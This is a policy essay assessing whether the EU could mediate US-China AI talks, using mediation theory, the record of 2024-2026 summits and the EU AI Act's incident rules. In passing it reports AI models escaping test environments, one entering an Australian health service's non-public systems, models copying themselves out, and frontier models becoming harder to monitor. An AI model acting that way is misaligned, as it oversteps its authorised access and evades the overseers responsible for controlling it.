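In *Should Peacemakers Take Sides?*, Favretto (2009) presents a model in which talks tend to succeed when a powerful third party is either strongly biased or unbiased, and to fail when it is mildly biased. The parties believe that a strongly biased power will use force to uphold the agreement, but doubt that a mildly biased one would. An unbiased power looks for terms that both can accept. Favretto supports the model with American and British interventions in the Balkans. The EU is not going to use military force to uphold an AI agreement between two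 nuclear powers, so the advantage of strong bias would not apply to it.

Contrary to Kydd and Svensson, Beber (2012) argues in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that third parties likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. His evidence for the first claim is qualitative, and he offers it only to show that the claim is plausible.

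Beber's second point affects all the comparisons. Neither the disputes mediators take on nor the mediators parties accept are random. A speaker cited in a paper from UCDP, Uppsala University's conflict-data programme, compared this with medicine: more people die in a hospital than in a student health centre, but that does not make the hospital worse at curing patients. If biased mediators step in where they have influence, or neutral ones get the cases that nobody else wants, their success rates partly reflect the cases. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper, finds that parties with a lot to hide from each other will accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too great, and that such a mediator can then be as effective as an unbiased one. Studies of completed mediations would miss the mediators that parties rejected as too biased.

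Several mediators can offset one another's bias. Menninga studied attempts to mediate civil wars between 1989 and 2005. Almost half of the attempts involved more than one mediator. Teams that included a friend of each side were more likely to produce an agreement, but only when the team was small. It was less clear-cut whether the agreements then stopped the violence.

*Leanings and Dealings* reports something similar for international organisations that mediated in civil wars between 1975 and 2004. Those whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members had no interest in the conflict, and trade leverage also helped. This result is more encouraging for the EU than most. If some member states were closer to Beijing and others to Washington, that division would make a common position difficult, but it could also give each power a participant in the talks whom it believed.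 However, a government that arms or finances one side in a civil war has a much stronger tie to that side than a member state that only wants good trade relations has to Beijing or Washington.

### An American ally as mediator

In talks on AI, the United States and China would bargain over what each gives up, such as American chip controls or the secrecy of Chinese laboratories. Each would then need some reason to trust that the other was not secretly training a larger model than agreed.

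Most EU countries are allies of the United States through NATO. If they therefore prefer American gains to Chinese ones, Kydd's argument implies that Europe's most believable message would be a warning to Washington that Beijing will not back down. European diplomats might say that China will never admit inspectors unless it gets more chips. American negotiators could reason that an ally would not ask them to make a needless concession. If the diplomats instead told Beijing that Washington will not back down, they would meet the same scepticism that Haig met in Argentina.

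But bias in Kydd's sense concerns the terms of the deal, and an ally can want different terms. If Washington thought European companies would profit from looser chip controls, it would discount European advice to loosen them. Kydd mentions in a footnote that a mediator might agree with one party on one issue and with the other on another. A European Union that shared American views on inspections and Chinese views on chips could in principle persuade Washington to give way on inspections and Beijing to give way on chips.

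Kydd also explains why good mediators are rare. The closer a third party is to one side, the more it knows about that side and the less it tends to know about the other. Haig had long worked with British officials, so he could judge that Britain would fight, but those same ties made him useless to the Argentines. The EU probably has a better idea of what Washington would accept than of what Beijing would. Its best information would then be about the United States, but Beijing, which needed that information, would have the least reason to believe it. European diplomats could ask Chinese officials about China's limits, but Fey and Ramsay's theorem suggests that the answers would add little, because Beijing would claim to be firm even if it were willing to compromise.

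Some questions in AI talks are technical and do not depend on anyone's resolve. One is whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run, which is similar to Fey and Ramsay's example of how much oil lies under a disputed territory. A mediator could help with such questions if it knew something about frontier models that the two governments did not. That condition is hard to meet because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of these models.

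A mediator's motives also matter less when both sides can examine the evidence themselves. If European equipment logged what ran in an American data centre, and Chinese engineers could test both the equipment and the log, Beijing would not have to take Europe's word for much. Fey and Ramsay note that an institution can still be useful by monitoring behaviour that the parties cannot otherwise observe. Europe could do more for trust this way than through a diplomat's assurances, since Beijing would expect an American ally to vouch for the Americans.

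Beijing might also accept an ally of the United States as mediator in the hope that it could get the Americans to make a concession and stick to it. Svensson lists this as one of four ways biased mediators can be effective, along with protecting their own side, revealing information and guarding against cheating on concessions. His example is the United States, which has long supported Israel. Most informed observers think that Israelis and Palestinians cannot make peace without American mediation, and in his view whatever progress they have made has come under American auspices.

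Some statistical evidence supports this idea too. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of mediation by state leaders in crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that the state challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was its ally. This suggests that mediators restrain their allies, but Kydd cautions that many of these mediators were great powers, which may have used rewards and threats to do it.

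A biased mediator is useful mainly because it can win concessions from the side it favours. Europe would struggle to do this, because it depends on the United States for defence far more than the United States depends on it. Washington might believe European advice to make a concession, but Europe would have little means of insisting. Beijing would therefore be accepting an American ally as mediator without gaining a better chance of American concessions.

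Menninga's findings suggest pairing Europe with a state that is close to Beijing. Europe would deliver unwelcome news to Washington, and its partner would deliver it to Beijing. The two mediators would have to coordinate, and both powers would have to accept them. Offering to mediate may be a poor way to begin. *Dispute or Mediator?*, a study of how mediation comes about, finds that attempts begun by third parties fail more often than those the warring sides propose themselves.

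## Whether Washington and Beijing want a mediator

The case for EU mediation assumes that the United States and China need a mediator and would accept the EU as one. The record of their talks is the best evidence on both points. American and Chinese officials have met to discuss AI since May 2024, and neither government has disclosed the presence of a third party at any of the meetings.

### Official talks since 2024

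The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to hold one. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration announced no second round before leaving office.

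On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published that commitment in their own accounts of the meeting. It required little change from either government, since neither was proposing to hand the decision to a machine, and it included no way to verify compliance.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Economic officials returned to the subject on 20 September, discussing a channel for AI concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026).

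The leaders agreed to that channel in Washington a few days later. China's official list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has nearly identical wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese text. The main difference is that the White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list uses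 "AI".

Xinhua also reports that the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

The accounts of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are harder to reconcile. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific understanding to CNBC. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says the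 leaders agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. These commitments differ, because a drone that chose its own target on a routine patrol would break the first but perhaps not the second.

China's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. It says Xi called for more "communication and coordination" on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". No White House readout of the meeting has come to light, so the American version rests on two television interviews. Neither side has explained how the military understanding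 would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The meeting lasted about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the leaders also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss. Beijing may have agreed to more than it published, but the public evidence for the Washington channel is much better than for anything decided in Shenzhen.

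By early December neither government had announced that the November exchange took place, though they may count the Shenzhen meeting as that exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce. The EU is a G20 member in its own right, so its leaders could raise AI there without being invited to mediate.

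### What each government says it wants

The Trump administration wants to work with China to manage some AI dangers, while staying ahead of it and keeping international bodies out. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Trump has also shown little interest in new rules at home. Mills reports that he said in Washington that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". According to BigGo Finance, he said on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, that he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence and would not allow it.

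Bessent, who speaks for the administration on the AI talks, has consistently given priority to staying ahead of China. In June he called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He sounded more cooperative on 10 November, when he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*). Exchanging testing methods does not require either government to let the other inspect a model.

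Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese firms had ordered few of them because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If he is right about the orders, looser chip controls would win fewer Chinese concessions than many outsiders assume, and a mediator would find it harder to broker a deal that exchanged chips for limits on training.

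Beijing is publicly more supportive of international rules than Washington. In Geneva in 2024, its diplomats said that AI should be governed mainly through the United Nations, and that July the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The UN suits China because every state has a vote in the General Assembly, many developing countries share China's complaint that a few rich countries control the technology, and the resolutions do not bind Chinese laboratories.

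China has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its headquarters would provisionally be in that city. Li said that governance was fragmented and that AI risked becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the organisation at that autumn's Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. Since Beijing wants to be the convener, it has little obvious reason to give Brussels that role. European states would be more useful to it as members, because their presence would make the organisation look less like a Chinese project.

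On the dangers of frontier models, though, China has chosen to deal with Washington directly. It called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Direct talks also let Xi present China as the United States' equal. In Shenzhen he described two major powers working out together how to coexist, and a European mediator would weaken that image.

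### "Pace the Frontier" and China's reply

The most prominent proposal for going further than an incident line came from Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, who wants to "pace the frontier" and tighten export controls at the same time.

The export controls matter to the proposal because Chinese laboratories could use an American slowdown to catch up. With fewer advanced chips, they would catch up more slowly, which would give the Americans time to be careful. Someone who thinks the United States should reach the most powerful systems first can therefore support both pacing and chip controls.

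The same logic gives Beijing a reason to refuse. China would have to accept slower progress in frontier AI and a tighter limit on its hardware, and would end up further behind than if it had refused. The foreign ministry's charge of fearmongering served China's interest, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe about the risks. Xi keeps calling for human control of AI, which suggests he doesn't think the risks are entirely invented.

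A mediator acting as a formulator might split the package, proposing that both countries first report their largest training runs, with no change to chip controls, and leave the harder bargain over chips and limits until each had some confidence in the reports. But neither government has adopted pacing as its policy, and Trump has ruled out strong regulation. A mediator can redraft the positions of two governments that want a deal, whereas here it would be redrafting a company's position. The EU would also start at a disadvantage in Beijing because von der Leyen has publicly taken up pacing.

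### Whether the dispute is ripe

I. William Zartman developed the main theory of when mediation can start. He calls a conflict "ripe" when the parties see themselves in a mutually hurting stalemate and can see a way out. In a mutually hurting stalemate, neither side can win by escalating, and the deadlock hurts both, though not necessarily equally. A recent or approaching catastrophe often makes the pain harder to ignore. To see a way out, each side only has to believe that a negotiated settlement is possible and that the other is looking for one too, even if the terms haven't been worked out.

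Both conditions concern what the parties perceive, so a stalemate that only outsiders can see does not count. Zartman considers ripeness necessary for serious negotiation but not sufficient, because leaders can still fail to act on it. El Salvador's civil war is a standard example of ripeness. In November 1989 left-wing guerrillas fought their way into the capital but could not topple the government, and the army could not destroy them. Both sides then turned to the United Nations, whose mediation led to a peace agreement in January 1992.

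Zartman relates the hurting stalemate to a change from one well-known game to another. Suppose each government can either race for the most capable AI or pace its development. The table ranks the four outcomes for one government, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | If losing the race is worst | If an uncontrolled race is worst |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other paces | 4 | 4 |
| Both pace | 3 | 3 |
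| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It paces and the other races | 1 | 2 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. The last column is the game of chicken. A government that expects its rival to race now does better to hold back, because it gets 2 rather than 1. This gives it a reason to look for a deal, but also a reason to pretend that it will never hold back. A mediator that knew it would hold back could be useful to the other side.

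Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China won belongs in the middle column. China's reply to Amodei fits there too, since a government that calls the danger exaggerated does not rank an uncontrolled race as the worst outcome. Neither side seems to feel stuck, either. Bessent thinks that China's chips are years behind, while Chinese laboratories sell models nearly as good as the American ones at lower prices, so each side can believe that another two years of competition will improve its position. The laboratory breakouts of July 2026 might have changed this, but the known damage was limited, and Washington has since tightened its chip controls.

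Even in the middle column, both governments might agree to pace if each could detect cheating quickly and start racing again before losing much. This would depend more on reliable verification than on a persuasive envoy, which is the best argument for the technical role CFG proposes for Europe.

The tariff war of spring 2025 was much closer to Zartman's description. Duties above 100% on each side had blocked much of the trade that both economies needed, and the obvious way out was for each government to lower its tariffs. In Geneva that May, each cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points, initially for 90 days. They needed a Swiss venue but no mediator to propose terms. A serious AI accident could make the AI race ripe for negotiation too, but Washington and Beijing might again settle the matter themselves.

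The smaller steps Washington and Beijing have taken do not require ripeness in this sense. An incident line does not weaken either side's position in the AI race, so both can have one while competing as hard as before.

### What the direct channels leave open

Washington and Beijing may no longer have needed a third party by 2026. Bessent called the leaders' meetings "historic in their frequency", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The governments now have a dialogue on AI and have agreed to set up an incident channel. Algeria, by contrast, was useful in Tehran because American and Iranian officials had no such access to each other.

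On the other reading, the channels exist but do not yet do much, and an outsider could make them work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public documents do not say who would staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. These gaps do not necessarily call for a mediator, and some suit one better than others.

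Definitions are the easiest gap to fill. The two governments share neither a public name for the technology nor a threshold for what counts as an incident. A third party could draft a threshold, for instance by requiring an alert whenever a model gains access to computers outside its developer's control. But American and Chinese specialists can do that too, and better drafting will not help if the threshold is missing because one government wants to keep its discretion.

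Establishing the facts of an incident is harder. If an American model broke out of a test and damaged a Chinese bank's computers, Washington could send an alert calling it an accident. Beijing would have to consider that a government behind a deliberate attack would say the same. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Investigators trusted by both governments could compare the laboratory's logs with the traces left in the bank's network.

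The timing of an alert would also be evidence. An attacker has little reason to warn its victim while the victim can still disconnect its machines, so an early alert is fairly believable by itself. An alert that arrives after Beijing has found the intruder is not, so outside investigators would matter most when the warning came late or never came. But they would need access to an American laboratory's records and a Chinese bank's network, which neither government has offered to anyone.

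Some AI incidents happen in third countries. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If a model did something similar in Europe, European investigators would have their own evidence, would not depend on what Washington or Beijing chose to tell them, and could share what they found with both. Europe would then be a useful witness, which is a smaller role than mediator and one the two powers would not have to agree to in advance.

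Verification would give an outsider the most to do, but there is almost nothing to verify yet. The September agreement commits the two governments to talk and to warn each other. Bessent's military understanding, if it exists, concerns who approves operations inside two secret command systems, which neither military would show to a European inspector. Limits on large training runs would be easier to check from outside, but neither government has offered any.

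The 2024 talks exposed a lack of continuity, as a change of president followed a single meeting. The present arrangements depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029. A standing secretariat could keep records, preserve agreed definitions and call the next meeting when a summit falls through. The two governments could also do this with a few of their own permanent officials, and they have already set up a Board of Trade to keep tariff talks going between summits.

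### Unofficial dialogues

Experts already do some of this work through "Track II" contacts, which take place without their governments' formal authority. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It has continued through three American presidential terms, and its participants have worked on shared definitions of AI terms in English and Chinese.

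The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Tsinghua's Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI systems, including bans on copying themselves without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for research into how states could verify one another's safety claims.

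A private organisation has also tried something closer to mediation. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that the Shaikh Group, which specialises in mediation, had convened two confidential meetings in Geneva in 2023. Scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts there, with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. Unlike the EU, the Shaikh Group had no market to protect and no AI law to defend.

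These groups can test ideas that officials would find risky to raise, and each side's experts can report back to their governments. But the groups cannot commit a government or open a laboratory to inspection. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also cited by EconoTimes, thinks official cooperation might begin with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. European researchers could contribute to such exchanges without a diplomatic mandate.

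### No invitation to Europe

Neither government is known to have publicly asked for, accepted or rejected a European role in their AI talks. Indirect evidence suggests that Washington would be reluctant. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, which China signed, and Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation in his speech there. Xi Jinping has long urged Europe to show more "strategic autonomy", by which he means more distance from Washington. That distance would make Europe a more convenient partner for China, but Xi's appeals are not an offer to let Europe mediate on AI.

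Governments often keep such approaches secret, so their silence does not prove a refusal. It is also less informative here because Washington and Beijing already have another way to talk. In November, they brought a third leader, Vladimir Putin, into their discussions for a summit on nuclear weapons and peace.

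## Whether writing AI rules qualifies the EU to mediate

Since neither the United States nor China has invited the EU to mediate, the case for a European mediator depends partly on what the EU could bring to the talks. One asset is the AI Act, which applies to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. It gives the EU definitions that a treaty could copy and a legal right to question those developers. It also lets the EU fine them, which is awkward for a mediator between their home countries.

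### What frontier developers must do

The Act's strictest duties for AI models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failure or misuse could do large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold that are unusually capable or widely used.

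Engineers estimate the computation by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released that December, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, yet it beat the Llama model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek ran.

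Developers of models with systemic risk have four main duties: to test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave; to assess and reduce the risks they find; to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models; and to protect the models against theft and tampering. The Commission's list of systemic risks, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026), includes cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, dangers to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials.

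A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese company was on the list. CERRE notes that the AI Office worked out the Code partly in a special forum with a small group of mostly American firms. Chinese developers would therefore have some reason to see it as a text that Europeans and Americans had already agreed on.

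### What has taken effect

The EU spent much of 2025 and 2026 loosening the AI Act. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness had called for cutting it back, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council and the Parliament agreed on it in early May 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the package postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other EU laws already regulate.

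The delay did not affect the frontier-model rules. Developers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order a company to correct a problem. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

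Enforcement has begun, but so far it consists of requests for information. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. More than 30 companies received requests, Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. It isn't publicly clear how many of them, if any, are Chinese.

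The AI Office then faced its first hard case, the laboratory breakouts of July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered some documents about them, but the office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

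The Act may not cover the breakouts at all. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act extends to models that escape a test environment. The law generally exempts testing before a model's release, which is when these models escaped. But the duty to notify the Commission can arise during training, so unreleased models are not entirely outside the Act. If the exemption applies, the Act does not cover the type of accident that gives Washington and Beijing the most obvious reason to talk.

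### What a treaty could borrow

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents without saying publicly what counts as one. The EU has already had to answer that question. Under the Code of Practice, a developer that learns its model was involved in a serious incident must send the AI Office a first report within a deadline that depends on the harm:

| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
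|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

American and Chinese negotiators could adopt the first two rows almost unchanged, because they describe events that either government would want to hear about, whatever its view of free speech or the role of the state. Beijing would probably strike out fundamental rights, and the negotiators could drop that item without damaging the rest. The deadlines would need more work because they govern reports from a company to its regulator, whereas a government whose banks are under attack from a foreign laboratory's model needs to know within hours.

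The computing threshold would be harder to transfer. A treaty that limited or inspected training runs above 10^25 operations would have covered Llama 3.1 and missed DeepSeek-V3, although the two models had similar abilities. Washington would be very unlikely to accept that. Chinese training runs have probably grown since 2024, but the problem will remain as long as American chip controls push Chinese developers to do more with less computation. A European drafter could propose a lower number or add a test of what the model can do, and the Commission has some practice in this because it can already designate models below the threshold. This would be useful work for a mediator, but the Act's text is public, and American and Chinese lawyers can copy it without involving the EU.

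The right to obtain information is harder to copy. Research on mediation suggests that a mediator is most useful when it knows something the parties have not told it. The AI Office can demand technical documents from American and Chinese developers under the same law, and it can test their models. Few other bodies outside the two countries have comparable powers. If a Chinese negotiator doubted that American laboratories tested their models for dangerous abilities, the AI Office might know whether they did.

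Several things limit this advantage:

- The Act excludes military and national-security uses, so the AI Office learns nothing from it about the command systems that Trump and Xi discussed.
- The Act obliges officials to keep companies' information confidential. The Commission can share it with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that protects its secrecy, so it could not simply hand OpenAI's test results to Beijing.
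- The AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

The AI Office also depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. In a November 2026 open letter, three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, Uuk reports. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The signatories want stronger enforcement and so have a reason to stress this dependence, but there is other evidence of it. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, Gao reports. CFG's plan for European verification requires a skill that the EU's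 own regulator is still acquiring.

### Mediating while enforcing

A mediator hears things in confidence that a regulator would want to act on. Suppose the EU brokered an agreement under which laboratories in both countries reported near misses, and a Chinese company disclosed that a model it also sells in Europe had copied itself to an outside server. European officials would then hold evidence of a possible breach of the AI Act, which makes no exception for facts that come up in mediation. Lawyers for Chinese and American companies would foresee this and advise them to say as little as possible.

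An EU envoy would normally work for the High Representative, while the AI Office belongs to the Commission, so different parts of the EU would handle mediation and enforcement. But Kaja Kallas, the High Representative, is also a vice-president of the Commission, and a foreign company might not rely on this separation without a formal barrier between the two roles.

The conflict has become sharper since August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the EU, describes supervision during the first year as very cooperative. A regulator that could not yet punish developers was fairly well placed to hear what they would say only in confidence. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was telling reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme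 cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Such statements are reasonable for a regulator after models have broken into other people's computers, but the UN advises mediators to avoid threats and public criticism of this kind.

The EU's disputes with AI companies could make it less acceptable as a mediator, even though the negotiations would be between Washington and Beijing. A government can accept a mediator that its companies dislike, but the Trump administration treats the success of American AI firms as a national interest. The Chinese government closely controls its own firms and would probably see a European fine on one of them as a matter between governments.

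Enforcement could still help the EU appear impartial to Beijing, which has reason to suspect that a NATO-aligned Europe would favour the United States. But European action against OpenAI and Anthropic is weak evidence of impartiality, because American firms dominate the European market and would attract most of the attention under any neutral rule. Von der Leyen also gave Beijing contrary evidence in June 2026. After American authorities had forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models, she told G7 leaders that the United States and the EU "need to be strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. The EU therefore risks Washington seeing it as a hostile regulator while Beijing sees it as an American partner.

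### The Brussels effect

The EU's reputation as a rule-maker comes largely from what Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies that want to sell in the EU have to follow its rules, and they often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Foreign governments may then pass similar laws. The standard example is the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which many multinational companies applied outside Europe and many governments imitated.

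CERRE notes that the EU hoped to repeat the Brussels effect with AI. Mok argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, a November 2025 chapter, that the effect is weaker this time. It works passively, through the pull of a large market, while the United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls. Many countries also want models trained on their own languages and under their own control, which makes them less willing to adopt foreign rules. Some governments and companies inside Europe call the AI Act excessive, which gives other countries less reason to copy it.

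Some companies have changed what they do. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects developers to have prepared documentation, appointed representatives in the EU and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Gao reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI says its labelling tools include hidden watermarks.

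It is harder to show that the EU has made frontier developers more careful. Anthropic published a policy for testing its models for catastrophic risks in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December, before the Act became law. The Code's safety chapter borrowed from that practice, so a company that keeps to its own policy can look as though it is following the EU's lead. A company also has no need to adopt European rules worldwide if it leaves a product out of the European market. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU an upcoming model that handled images as well as text, because the rules were too unpredictable.

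Neither government has copied the Act. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and in his AI Action Plan of July 2025 he attacked international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, as Mok recounts. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but CERRE finds them broadly consistent with Biden's approach. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as in Biden's 2023 order and ten times the European figure. The closest thing in Congress to the EU's system is a bill that Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026. Mills reports that it would create an AI Safety Board with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Trump would have to sign the bill for it to become law.

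China regulates AI for its own reasons. Its requirement to label AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, eleven months before the EU's. Beijing prefers the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, to Brussels as a source of international standards. According to Mok, China's action plan on global AI governance, which Premier Li Qiang presented in July 2025, proposes a leading role for that agency.

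A stronger Brussels effect would not necessarily make the EU a better mediator, because the effect spreads EU rules without other governments' agreement, which a mediator needs. CERRE's description of the EU as "somewhat isolated" but also in a "pivotal position" is more relevant. Under Biden, the United States stood between the Chinese and European approaches to AI, and its support for the European side isolated China. CERRE thinks the EU has inherited that middle position now that Washington has moved towards stronger state direction of its industry. But the Biden administration used its position to strengthen one side. If the EU is pivotal in the same sense, it has influence because it could join a coalition, and it would lose some of that influence by promising not to take sides.

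### Von der Leyen's invitation to the laboratories

In her State of the Union address of 16 September 2026, von der Leyen made the EU's most prominent recent attempt to turn its rules into international influence. She warned that AI could enable hacking on an unprecedented scale and that self-improving models were a growing danger. She argued that politicians should be as clear as the company chiefs who were saying it was time to slow down on such models. She promised to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

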